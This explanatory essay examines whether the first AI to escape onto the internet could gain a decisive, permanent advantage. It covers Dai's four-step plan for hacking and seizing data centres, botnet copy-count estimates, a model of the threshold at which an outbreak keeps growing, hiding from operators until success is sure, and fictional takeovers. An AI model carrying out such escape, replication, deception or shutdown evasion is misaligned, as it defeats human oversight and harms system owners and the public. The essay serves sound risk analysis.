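# Could the first powerful AI to get loose on the internet gain a decisive advantage?

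## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

On one view, the first powerful AI system to escape its developers' control and act on the internet might gain a lead that no government, company or rival AI could ever reverse. This view belongs to a wider debate about whether advanced AI will concentrate power or spread it widely. Its roots go back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would do the same, until machines far surpassed human ability. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces the idea from Good through the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the debate's vocabulary.

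Suppose a company leaves a new model running in a test environment on a Friday evening. The model finds a flaw in the barrier between that environment and the internet, breaks into a few hundred poorly guarded servers and starts copies of itself on them without human help (self-replication). The copies look for more flaws, and each new batch of servers gives them more compute (the hardware and processing time needed to run or train an AI system). On Monday the company switches off the original. By then the copies are running on machines in forty countries, forming a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) run by an AI. Some of those machines are inside the networks of rival AI developers, where the copies sabotage the training of any system that might have competed. The model may have been only slightly better than its closest competitor, but it had a head start of a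 few days.

### How large a lead counts as decisive

Bostrom called a lead of this kind a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Its holder could use it to set up a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency would be "strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems" and could prevent any challenge to itself.

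An actor can have a decisive advantage and not use it. In the late 1940s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted. As Pimpale recounts, the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Such a war also might not have brought domination. One commenter on Grace's guide pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it. Bostrom thought a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would be more likely than a human group to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton, partly because people are averse to risk on that scale.

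Pimpale finds Bostrom's wording too loose to apply and offers a narrower test. An actor has a decisive advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues. Because the test includes will, the same capability could give one actor a decisive advantage but not another. A disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity might serve a terrorist group but would not be an option for a democracy. For an escaped AI, the narrower test is easier to investigate, since it asks whether the AI can stop the next system from catching up, not whether it dominates the world. The test is also easier to meet, because an actor that freezes its rivals' technology does not yet rule them. Pimpale calls the advantage decisive on the grounds that domination would follow in time.

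An AI could fail both tests and still do enormous harm. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) therefore introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Catastrophic here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with 10 million or more deaths. An AI that attacked too early, killed hundreds of millions of people and was destroyed in the attempt would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the longer chapter that Sotala was summarizing, argues that such an AI would not have to be superintelligent, because the crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI upward. Showing that an escaped AI could cause a disaster therefore does not establish that its lead would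 be permanent.

### Takeoff and the gap between projects

Bostrom's own question was whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future. He thought the answer depended mainly on the speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far the leading project is ahead of its nearest follower. In the historical technology races he examined, that lead ranged from a few months to a few years.

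An example with invented numbers illustrates how the two interact. Suppose takeoff multiplies a system's ability about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, and the leading project starts six months before the next one. If the doublings come at a steady pace, the leader's margin at the end of its own takeoff depends only on how long that takeoff lasts.

| Length of takeoff | Time per doubling | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
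|---|---|---|
| Ten years | One year | 1.4 times |
| One year | About five weeks | 32 times |
| One month | About three days | About 1,000 times (the follower has not started) |

Growth could also speed up during the takeoff. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the first of ten doublings in a one-year takeoff lasts six months and the last about nine hours. A follower six months behind has not quite finished its first doubling when the leader completes its tenth, so the leader is ahead by a factor of about 500 instead of 32. Bostrom had this effect in mind when he argued that a project could start its takeoff before the leader had finished and still end up far inferior.

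A project that leads its nearest rival does not necessarily have an advantage over the rest of the world. In a dissent included in Grace's guide, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that a project able to steal faster than the world economy grows would not have to outproduce anyone. Christiano replied that this only works if the project is better at theft than the rest of the world, and he thought AI seemed more suited to productive work than to conflict. Their exchange is directly relevant to an AI that survives by breaking into other people's computers.

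The gap can also change during the race. Bostrom lists several influences, including how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate or seize the winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead once far enough ahead. RAND, an American policy research institute, has modeled two competing economies to find out when a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting limit on the rival's ability to compete. RAND warns against both overreacting to leads that will fade and neglecting those that will last. However, the model covers economies that already have industries and budgets, which an escaped program doesn't have when it starts.

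Forecasts of takeoff speed differ by orders of magnitude. Pimpale links the older expectation of a takeoff within hours or weeks to a kind of AI that would need no lengthy training. He thinks a takeoff based on large language models, the type behind current systems, would take months or years at the fastest. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes the slower kind as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, that means one to ten years. In the table above, the margins for a one-year takeoff and a ten-year takeoff are very different.

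### A jump in ability and a jump in power

A discontinuity is a jump in capability or power much larger than the earlier trend would predict. It is easy to confuse with fast growth. If a system's ability has doubled every month for two years and doubles again next month, it is growing very fast but without a discontinuity. The distinction may matter little for the gap between projects, since, as Grace notes, extremely fast progress separates a leader from its followers much as an abrupt jump would. It matters more for everyone else, because a break from the trend is harder to prepare for than growth that follows it.

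Ability and power also need not rise together. Ability is what a system can do with the resources it has, and power is how much of the world it controls. Grace points out that all the running copies of an AI program might together outperform humanity and still hold no strategic advantage, because different owners would be directing them to different ends. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way. Under the threshold argument, power might also jump when ability barely rises, because takeover by hacking fails below some level of ability and snowballs above it.

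Power can grow without a jump of either kind. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) lists four routes by which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. In one, AIs make up a growing share of the economy while people find it ever more profitable to hand over control. The routes can combine. For example, an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power might later find a way to make itself far more capable, and it would then start from a strong position.

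### What "first" means

In Bostrom's picture, projects race to build a system, and the first to build it wins. If AIs can escape, "first" could mean the first built, the first to escape or the first to act, and these could be three different systems. Suppose one company finishes the strongest AI in the world in January and keeps it on isolated machines. In March, a second company's model copies itself to a rented server abroad and stays quiet. In May, a third company's model, weaker than either, starts seizing computers across the internet.

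The weakest of the three may move first because it is the least cautious. A system that expects to win easily next year has a reason to wait, but a weaker one may expect to fall further behind, or may misjudge its chances. Sotala observes that an AI that turns on its creators need not be trying to take over the world. It might only want a position from which it can act more freely and defeat takeover attempts by other, more powerful AIs. The strength an AI needs before it makes such a move could therefore vary a good deal with its goals and assets.

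The order of events then affects everyone's prospects. The May attack might put every developer and government on alert, so that the stronger systems lose their opening. It might equally exhaust the defenders and leave the quiet system from March better placed than before. "First mover" is best taken to mean the first AI to act on the internet outside its developers' control. That AI need not be the most capable in existence, or even the most capable one on the loose.

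"Outside its developers' control" also covers several situations. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration from inside. Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone else's system by technical means or trickery. Human criminals do this every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year, which societies have largely managed to live with, in good part because defenders find and repair flaws at least as soon as attackers find them.

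An AI system breaks out when it reaches networks beyond the test or work environment that should contain it, while still running on its developer's hardware. The developer can end a breakout by switching off its own machines, but can't do so after a full escape, when the AI runs on hardware the developer can't reach or shut down. In infiltration from inside, an AI already works within an organisation and uses the access it has for its job for other purposes. In October 2026, Sourbut wrote that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, while full escape and infiltration were hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

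Taken literally, the claim is about an AI that has already appeared. In mid-2026 AI agents acted on real outside systems without anyone's permission, most famously when OpenAI models under test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of that summer's incidents at Level 2 on its own scale for loss of control. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the OpenAI agent had not gone rogue, since it was carrying out its assigned task and had found a way to cheat. That is a fair point about motive, but an agent can also escape its developer's control while carrying out an assigned task. More importantly, breaking out does not by itself stop the developer from shutting the AI down. The claim still open is about the first AI that can escape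 shutdown and keep the resources it seizes.

There are four positions on this claim. The boldest is that such an AI could win outright, because its power would snowball once it passed a threshold. Gradualists, as AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases them, expect many projects of nearly equal strength, with coalitions counterbalancing any frontrunner. A third group accepts that growth will be gradual but argues that a lead can still become decisive. A fourth thinks the first escape could be decisive only during a short period. The four positions differ on whether an AI can get out, copy itself and keep running; whether it could evade detection and outpace defenders who also have AI; how far ahead it would be, and whether it could shut others out; and whether controlling computers would amount to controlling the world.

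## The case that the first AI loose on the internet could win outright

The boldest of the four positions has a short, clear statement in a comment from August 2019. It appeared in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion for people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The commenter, apparently the computer engineer Wei Dai, asked whether anyone had seen the argument before and described a strategy in four steps:

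1. Take over a computing centre that belongs to someone else, either by hacking or by tricking its staff.
2. Expand into that centre, so that the AI runs on more hardware than before.
3. Repeat with other centres, from the least secure to the best defended, using the extra capability gained each time.
4. Defend the whole and work out how to take over or neutralise the rest of the world.

Dai proposed that AI capabilities would jump when this strategy became likely to succeed. This is because an AI can use captured hardware to become more capable. If it hijacks a data centre, it can fill the machines with copies of itself and set them to work on the next break-in. A criminal gang can sell what it finds there or rent out the machines, but the hijacking doesn't give it more members or make them better at their work.

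An AI that attacks the weakest targets first needs only enough ability at the start to break into those, because it can then run more copies of itself on the captured computers and use them against harder targets. Suppose that 100 copies of an AI can break into university computer clusters but not into commercial cloud providers, and that 2,000 copies can break into the cloud providers but not into the data centres of rival AI developers. If ten university clusters have room for 2,000 copies and the cloud providers have room for 100,000, an AI that started with 100 copies may eventually be able to break into a rival developer. A small difference in how well competing models can break into university clusters might therefore determine which of them ends up with all of this computing power and which get none.

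The last of the four steps takes the AI most of the way from a very large botnet to a decisive strategic advantage, and Dai gave it one line. A defender of the argument can partly excuse this, because the AI would not need to know at the start how it would complete that step. By the time it had to deal with the world beyond computers, it would have far more hardware than when it left its developer, and it might have used that hardware to train a better successor.

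### Why a partial success may be worth nothing

Improving at most skills brings roughly proportionate gains. A thief who becomes 10 per cent better can expect to steal somewhat more. Dai argued that seizing other people's hardware in order to take over the world is different, because an AI that gets only a tenth of the way loses what it has gained when its attacks give it away and defenders hunt it down. So the strategy becomes feasible only above some chance of success, below which almost nobody tries and the few who do soon fail.

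If that is right, a history without takeovers is weak evidence of safety. We would see few attempts and no successes whether the best AI had half the ability it needs to take over or nine-tenths of it.

The claim that almost nobody tries rests on fear of failure, which AIs may not share. One reply in the thread suggested that some AIs would be much more cautious than people and others much less, because they might weigh the future against the present very differently. Reckless AIs would make premature bids for power ("sinister stumbles") that people could learn from, but they would also be more willing to gamble with the whole planet. Another commenter wondered whether an AI could take over a second computing centre before anyone detected it in the first, since the owners would presumably shut the first one down.

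An AI that does not know whether its escape has been detected could decide to act quickly. In the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, whose plot draws on machine-learning research from 2022, an AI escapes onto a single cloud server while the researcher who started the experiment is asleep. The AI does not know whether its developer has noticed. If nobody has, hiding for years or even decades would give it better odds than a fast takeover. But it has only one copy, so one shutdown would end it, and it chooses to move fast. It steals several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency and within days is renting computing power at $50 million an hour.

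Fiction is no evidence that any of this is feasible, but the choice it describes is real. An AI with a single copy has little to lose by growing quickly, even if that makes it easier to spot. The AI in the story also buys much of what it would otherwise have to hack. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, had noted that an AI with some money could get a much larger boost than its budget would suggest by spending it all on renting hardware for a short time. The money that rents 1,000 machines for a year also rents 365,000 machines for a day.

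### How the argument differs from hardware overhang

The idea that an AI could jump in power by spreading across existing machines predates Dai's comment. A hardware overhang exists when computers have improved faster than AI software, so that once the software arrives, far more hardware is available than one copy needs. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave figures to show that an overhang was plausible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of fields. Two estimates put the human brain's computing capacity at 100 trillion and 100,000 trillion operations per second. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer managed 10,000 trillion, although the two kinds of operation are not directly comparable. On those numbers, the hardware for an AGI might already have existed before the software did. Whoever wrote that software could run thousands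 or millions of copies almost immediately.

Dai thought this older argument for a jump was flawed, because for any AI that becomes powerful by filling the spare hardware, a slightly worse AI will arrive slightly earlier and fill the same hardware. Suppose the software improves from 60 per cent of its eventual quality to 75, then 90, then 100, at intervals of six months. Each version can spread across the same million servers. AI power then climbs steeply in four stages, and the final version gains only a little over the one before.

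Hacking breaks this pattern, in which a slightly worse AI gets a slightly smaller share. Defenders catch the slightly worse AI, so the world's computers remain available to the first AI that can take and hold them. Gradualists disagree, arguing that slightly weaker systems would already have used up the easy targets. If they are wrong, smooth progress in ability can still produce a jump in power.

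One participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* defended the overhang argument by supposing that a missing insight is holding AI back. An AI that arrives a little earlier would then either come before the insight and be too weak to use the spare hardware, or come after it and be the one that jumps. This is a good reply if progress depends on a single large insight. Sotala and Yampolskiy had drawn a similar contrast: a long series of 1 per cent upgrades would bring a gradual transition, while a single upgrade from chimpanzee level to roughly human level would not. The older overhang argument therefore needs a jump in the software, and the main advantage of Dai's argument is that it does not.

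The two ideas also overlap. Another comment in the thread took Bostrom's "hardware overhang" to cover a group of sudden-takeoff scenarios, including takeover by hacking. In that wider sense, the overhang includes every poorly guarded computer on the internet, though only a skilled enough intruder can use them.

### From copying to snowballing

The first half of Dai's strategy had appeared seven years earlier in Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), which compared what it takes to add a worker among humans and among digital minds. A human child needs nine months of gestation and then two or three decades before it can do productive work. A digital mind can copy itself very quickly and needs only access to hardware, so the number of copies depends mainly on how much hardware it can buy or take.

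Sotala estimated that a thief could run about 12,000 copies of a mind on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The estimate used data from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science. Folding@home had about 290,000 active machines with a combined speed of about 1,000 trillion operations per second, or roughly 3.4 billion per machine. Sotala assumed that future personal computers would be a hundred times as powerful and that a mind would need 10 trillion operations per second, so each copy would need about 29 computers. The total of 12,000 copies assumes a botnet of 350,000 computers, the largest in the studies Sotala cited. Another study put the effective size of botnets at no more than a few thousand machines in most cases, and 3,000 machines would hold only about 100 copies.

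Sotala called the estimate relatively conservative because it assumed that the AI could hack no more computers than the best human criminals of the time. That assumption also limits the AI to 12,000 copies, although 12,000 tireless programmers would have a fair chance of breaking into computers that the criminals had not, which could then run more copies.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reported an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and by Bostrom that extra resources help with almost any goal. An AI that pursues its goals efficiently would therefore tend to copy itself, break into other machines and collect resources, whatever those goals were and even if it had no hostility to people. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cited computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine unaided, as evidence of how fast software can spread. The Code Red worm took 14 hours to infect more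 than 359,000 computers. The later Slammer worm reached over 90 per cent of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes and had infected at least 75,000 after half an hour.

Slammer shows that an attack can spread before people have time to meet and respond, but also why fast spread alone does not amount to a takeover. Slammer relied on one flaw, so after ten minutes it had nearly run out of machines to infect. Each infected machine gave it another place to attack from but no new abilities. Dai's strategy needs an attacker that becomes able to take over harder targets as it grows. A reply in the 2019 thread, apparently from Sotala, conceded that neither earlier paper had explicitly mentioned using the new capability to break into more systems, although the idea seemed implicit in them.

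This route could worry even people who doubt that an AI would explosively improve itself, or "foom". *Why AI may not foom* considers the possibility that an AGI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined would still take decades to double its own intelligence, because it would progress only at their pace. Yet the essay treats it as a serious risk that the first successful AGI would quickly hack many of the computers on the internet and use their computing power to make itself superintelligent. Stolen hardware could thus cause explosive improvement that better software alone would not. The essay's remedy is "AI boxing", confining an AI so that it cannot reach the outside world.

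### How capable the first mover would have to be

Sotala's earlier work made the point that an AI need not be superintelligent to be dangerous. A reply in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, apparently from Sotala, applied this point to hacking. According to the reply, enough skill at offensive hacking for an attack to snowball would be a "crucial capability" that could allow even a comparatively "dumb" AGI to take over.

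This weakens the common reassurance that current systems still fail at many things people find easy. An AI that was good enough at finding flaws in software could seize computers even if it were poor at managing a business, useless in a biology laboratory and clumsy at persuasion, so a general measure of its intelligence would be a poor guide to the danger.

However, hacking skill is crucial in this sense only if the rest of the takeover follows from it. An AI that controlled millions of computers but had no other skills would have to use them to train a better successor, or else buy or coerce help from people. Either would take time, during which the AI would have to keep control of the computers. An argument that assumes a less capable AI at the start therefore depends more on what that AI can build with stolen hardware.

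### A model of the threshold

A small model makes the idea of a threshold more precise. Its numbers are invented, and none of the authors discussed here proposed it. Suppose an escaped AI holds some number of sites, each a group of machines that can run it. Defenders shut down each site at a constant rate, and each site leads to new ones at another constant rate. The reproduction number, R, is the rate of new sites divided by the rate of shutdowns. It equals the average number of new sites that each site leads to before it is shut down, much as epidemiologists count the new infections that each case causes.

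If R is below 1, every outbreak dies out. The first site leads to R others on average, those lead to R × R more, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − R) sites.

If R is above 1, an outbreak may never end, but it may also die out early through bad luck. Let q be the chance that an outbreak starting from one site dies out. The AI next either loses that site, with probability 1/(1 + R), or uses it to seize another, with probability R/(1 + R). If it seizes another, the outbreaks from both sites must die out, which has probability q². So q = 1/(1 + R) + (R/(1 + R)) × q². For R above 1, the relevant solution is q = 1/R, so the outbreak survives with probability 1 − 1/R.

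| R | Average number of sites ever held | Chance that the first site leads to no others | Chance that the outbreak never dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 56% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 51% | 0 |
| 1.2 | No limit | 45% | 17% |
| 2 | No limit | 33% | 50% |

The table supports Dai's suspicion that failures give little warning. When R rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the AI gets most of the way to the threshold, but about half of all attempts still end at the first site. The average rises from 5 sites to 20 because a few outbreaks become much larger. Someone could easily miss this change after studying only a handful of failed attempts, but would see it after studying hundreds.

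But crossing the threshold does not by itself make growth fast. If a site lasts a week on average, an outbreak at R = 1.2 doubles about every three and a half weeks and takes about eight months to grow a thousandfold. At R = 2, it doubles about every five days and grows a thousandfold in seven weeks. An AI that had only just crossed the threshold would probably fail, and if it succeeded, it would at first grow slowly enough for people to respond.

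Dai's third step makes R depend on how much the AI already holds. For example, if R is 0.8 when the AI has one site and rises by 0.02 with each further site, up to a limit of 1.5, then R is exactly 1 at 11 sites. An outbreak smaller than this critical size tends to shrink, while a larger one tends to grow and speed up as it grows.

| Sites held | R at that size | Chance that the outbreak never dies out |
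|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 11 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 20 | 1.18 | 88% |
| 30 | 1.38 | 99% |

An AI that started at R = 0.8 would always fail without the feedback, but the feedback gives a lone copy about a 2 per cent chance of success. At those odds, 38 independent attempts would have an even chance of producing at least one success. If the AI is slightly more skilled, so that R starts at 0.9, the critical size falls from 11 sites to 6 and a lone copy's chance of success rises to 5 per cent.

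In the model, an AI could also use money to improve its odds. If it rented 20 sites under false names before attacking anyone, it would start beyond the critical size, with an 88 per cent chance of success. A head start could help in the same way. An AI that had quietly collected 20 sites would have much better prospects than an equally skilled rival that had not yet found its second.

The model is less dramatic than Dai's account in that the chance of success from a single site rises smoothly with skill, without jumping from hopeless to nearly certain. The jump comes afterwards, because an outbreak either fades away or keeps growing.

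The argument then depends on whether R rises with size. Seized hardware speeds up some kinds of work more than others. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a task runs on many processors. If a share f of the work can be divided among n processors, the task runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. When 95 per cent of the work can be divided, a thousand processors make it about 20 times as fast, and adding more barely helps. A search for weak points in 10,000 separate organisations can be divided almost completely among copies of an AI, but a long, careful operation against one well-guarded target may not be. Extra copies would therefore help an AI take many more sites like those it can already take, but might help much less with the better-defended sites that Dai's strategy requires next.

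Growth also makes further spread more difficult, because the remaining targets are harder to break into and a larger outbreak attracts more attention. If these effects outweigh the gain from extra hardware, R falls as the AI grows, and the outbreak levels off at the size where R reaches 1. The result would be a large botnet that is hard to remove and might do great damage for years without ever gaining a decisive advantage.

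### Recent statements of the view

The best-known recent escape scenario describes how an AI could go from controlling computers to controlling the world, a step Dai left open. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devote the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to a fictional AI called Sable. Sable is not yet superintelligent when it gets a copy of itself out of its developer's control. It stays hidden, raises money and finds people to work for it. Later it releases an engineered disease that leaves humanity dependent on AI for treatment. It eventually becomes superintelligent, and humanity dies out.

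Sable wins by secrecy and patience, so its success depends less on a runaway series of break-ins than Dai's strategy does. In the model, it keeps R above 1 mainly by making its losses rare. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one possible path and argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the route, just as a spectator can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. The comparison helps only if the AI is that much stronger than everyone opposing it, including other AIs. Sable isn't that strong when it escapes, so the early part of the story depends on nobody finding it.

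Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI agents. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet".

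The forecast describes what a swarm could do if AI kept improving at its current rate and the swarm were about as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei presented it as a worry, gave no probability, and used it to argue that companies should take enough time to make their models safe. Several security specialists have doubted the forecast.

Amodei's forecast is also a smaller claim than Dai's. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, less than Sourbut's estimate of the yearly cost of human cybercrime. Amodei predicted a lasting botnet, but not that the swarm would rule the world or that its lead over other AIs would be permanent. Amodei did expect the scale of damage to keep increasing after that if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

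Such a botnet would complete the first three of Dai's steps, but not necessarily the last. The word "persistent" matters in the forecast because a botnet must replace its losses to survive attempts to remove it, which in the model means keeping R at 1 or above. The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027.

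## The gradualist answer

Wei Dai's argument assumes that the first AI able to grow by spreading across the internet will find many poorly guarded machines that no other AI has taken over. Paul Christiano thinks this is unlikely. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (2018), he said that nobody would be able to send out a human-level AI to seize every computer, because the easy ones would "have already been taken over by much dumber AIs". The new AI would join a "soup of a bunch of very powerful systems", many of them almost as good as it is.

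Ten months later, a commenter in the 2019 thread put this objection to Dai from memory and guessed that it came from Christiano's second interview on the podcast. Christiano had made it in the first, where it followed from his broader view of how AI will arrive. He expected what most people would call very fast progress, with perhaps two years between AI that has a very significant economic effect and AI that can do everything. He disagreed with believers in a sudden takeoff about what the world would look like before AI could do everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so the most powerful systems would appear in an economy that weaker ones had already transformed.

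### A slightly worse version usually comes first

Christiano's main evidence is a pattern in the history of technology. People built bad computers before fast ones, and weak, expensive, unreliable explosives before powerful ones. This is probably because an inferior version of a valuable capability is usually worth something too, so somebody builds it as soon as they can. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) quotes Christiano's financial version of the argument. If someone can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform the world. The earlier investor would by now have the profits, and perhaps the military strength, to oppose the later one.

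Christiano limited the claim to things that people are trying hard to improve. The number of books in the world could jump, because nobody was trying to maximise it. He expected no such jump in how quickly information travels, or in how clever or economically valuable AI is.

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps of this kind in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. The researchers calculated how many years early each advance came. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers then judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the advance to count as a clear break from it.

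*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found clear jumps, each worth at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, in 12 of the 38 trends it examined. Ten events produced all of these jumps. On average, the jumps supplied about 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. It described its cases as "likely to be heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities (AI Impacts, 2019). A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, as the survey's author assumed, the rate would be 8 per cent. But some of AI Impacts' trends covered fairly short periods, so the researchers may have missed jumps outside them.

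Large jumps are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare, and one of them is a problem for Christiano's argument because it occurred in something close to his own example. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable increased the speed of messages across the ocean by the equivalent of 2,085 years of earlier progress. Telegraphs had already spread on land, but they didn't speed up the Atlantic crossing until a cable could span all of it. An AI's skill at hacking might similarly improve for years before it gave the AI lasting control of any computers.

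Christiano considered nuclear weapons by far the strongest exception to his pattern. AI Impacts estimated that the jump in energy released per weight of explosive equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but found no clear gain in energy per dollar. Christiano replied that physics gave much better reasons to expect a jump there than anyone has given for AI. Yet the physics resembles Dai's argument, since a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each fission sets off fewer than one other on average and grows if it sets off more. Answering Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that an almost critical reactor existed about an hour before the first critical one, in Chicago.

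The record for AI itself looks smoother. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. It also found no such jump from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in neural networks, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

All of this is more relevant to jumps in ability than to jumps in power. AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI might abruptly change things like one entity's share of the world's wealth, but none of the 38 trends it studied was a measure of how much one actor controlled compared with others. Someone could expect hacking ability to rise smoothly, as chess ratings did, and still agree with Dai about what happens when it passes the threshold.

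### Who reaches the easy targets first

A gradualist answering Dai has to explain why smooth progress in ability would prevent a jump in power. The gradualist's explanation is that weaker systems would change the internet before a stronger one arrived.

Suppose one year's best AI can break into 100,000 servers of a certain kind, and the next year's can break into 130,000. If owners have repaired the first 100,000 by then, the newer system has only 30,000 targets left, even though it is better at hacking. In the previous section's model, each generation's skill raises the reproduction number, but repairs prompted by the previous generation's attacks have lowered it.

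If almost nobody attempts a takeover at poor odds, as Dai supposed, the easy targets would stay untouched. That may hold for an AI that wants the whole world, but criminals and security researchers can profit from AI without expecting to conquer anything. A gang that uses an AI to break into 50 companies and gets caught at 45 may still make a good living from the other five, and security researchers are paid to find flaws one at a time. Both groups therefore have reason to use each new system as soon as they can get it.

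Repairing a flaw in an easy target closes it to everyone, but a server that a weaker AI or a criminal has merely taken over may still be open to a stronger intruder, who can throw out the first one. Christiano spoke of computers that dumber AIs had taken over. Those AIs would keep a newcomer out only if they fixed the flaws they had used to get in and kept watch. They would have a motive to do so, but a slightly better hacker might still get past them.

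The objection also depends on how much time passes between systems. If the newer system in the example arrives after a month, when owners have repaired only 20,000 servers, it has 110,000 targets and is better off than its predecessor was. Programmers also keep writing new software with new flaws. Weaker systems prompt owners to repair flaws only if people outside the laboratory can use those systems. A company that keeps its best models to itself for several generations could have one far more capable than any system the world's defences have faced.

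Christiano, the best-known gradualist, accepted much of this. Speed was the consideration that made him most sympathetic to a fast takeoff. If AI systems gained the equivalent of a doubling in brain size every three months, only a few months might separate a barely useful system from one that conferred a strategic advantage, and its developer could keep it secret in the meantime. He also thought that a military aiming for a decisive advantage could make one more likely. To illustrate the size of the disagreement, he suggested that others might put the chance of a decisive advantage at two-thirds, while he would put it at a quarter. According to Astral Codex Ten, he later gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

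### Failed outbreaks as warnings

If AIs approach the threshold gradually, some will probably try to cross it too early. One might seize a few hundred servers and lose them within a week, and a later one might hold several thousand for a month. Defenders would learn from each attempt which flaws the AI used and how it hid. Christiano compared AI development to pressing a new button every day. Some presses would go badly and make everyone unhappy, but the world would not end "until you push the button the 60th time".

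Such failures might also help developers agree on restraint. In the second interview (Wiblin and Harris 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*), Christiano said that whether people could coordinate would depend a good deal on the signals they got beforehand, and that clearer near misses would make it easier to reach enough agreement. He thought coordination was more likely to work if training the strongest systems cost tens of billions of dollars, since only a few organisations would then have to agree.

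But a cautious AI would not try until it expected to succeed. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to catch it, but it would act once it was sure of hiding everything. Its ability to hide can therefore improve smoothly while its behaviour changes all at once, and until that change its operators would see only a system that behaved well.

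Gradualists can reply that AIs are likely to differ in caution, as a commenter in the 2019 thread suggested. If 20 different systems come near the threshold, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being reckless enough to make an early attempt, the chance that at least one tries is 88 per cent. If all 20 are copies of one model with the same temperament, the chance may be only 10 per cent. The warning argument is therefore stronger in a world with many developers and many kinds of AI, which is also the world gradualists expect. People can also create warnings by ordering an AI to spread, however cautious it is.

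Waiting is also risky. If a cautious AI stays inside its developer's systems, the developer may retrain it or replace it with a newer model before it is ready. If a reckless system attacks in the meantime and owners repair the flaws it used, the cautious AI can no longer use those flaws either. However, it might learn from the other AI's failed attack what defenders notice and how quickly they respond.

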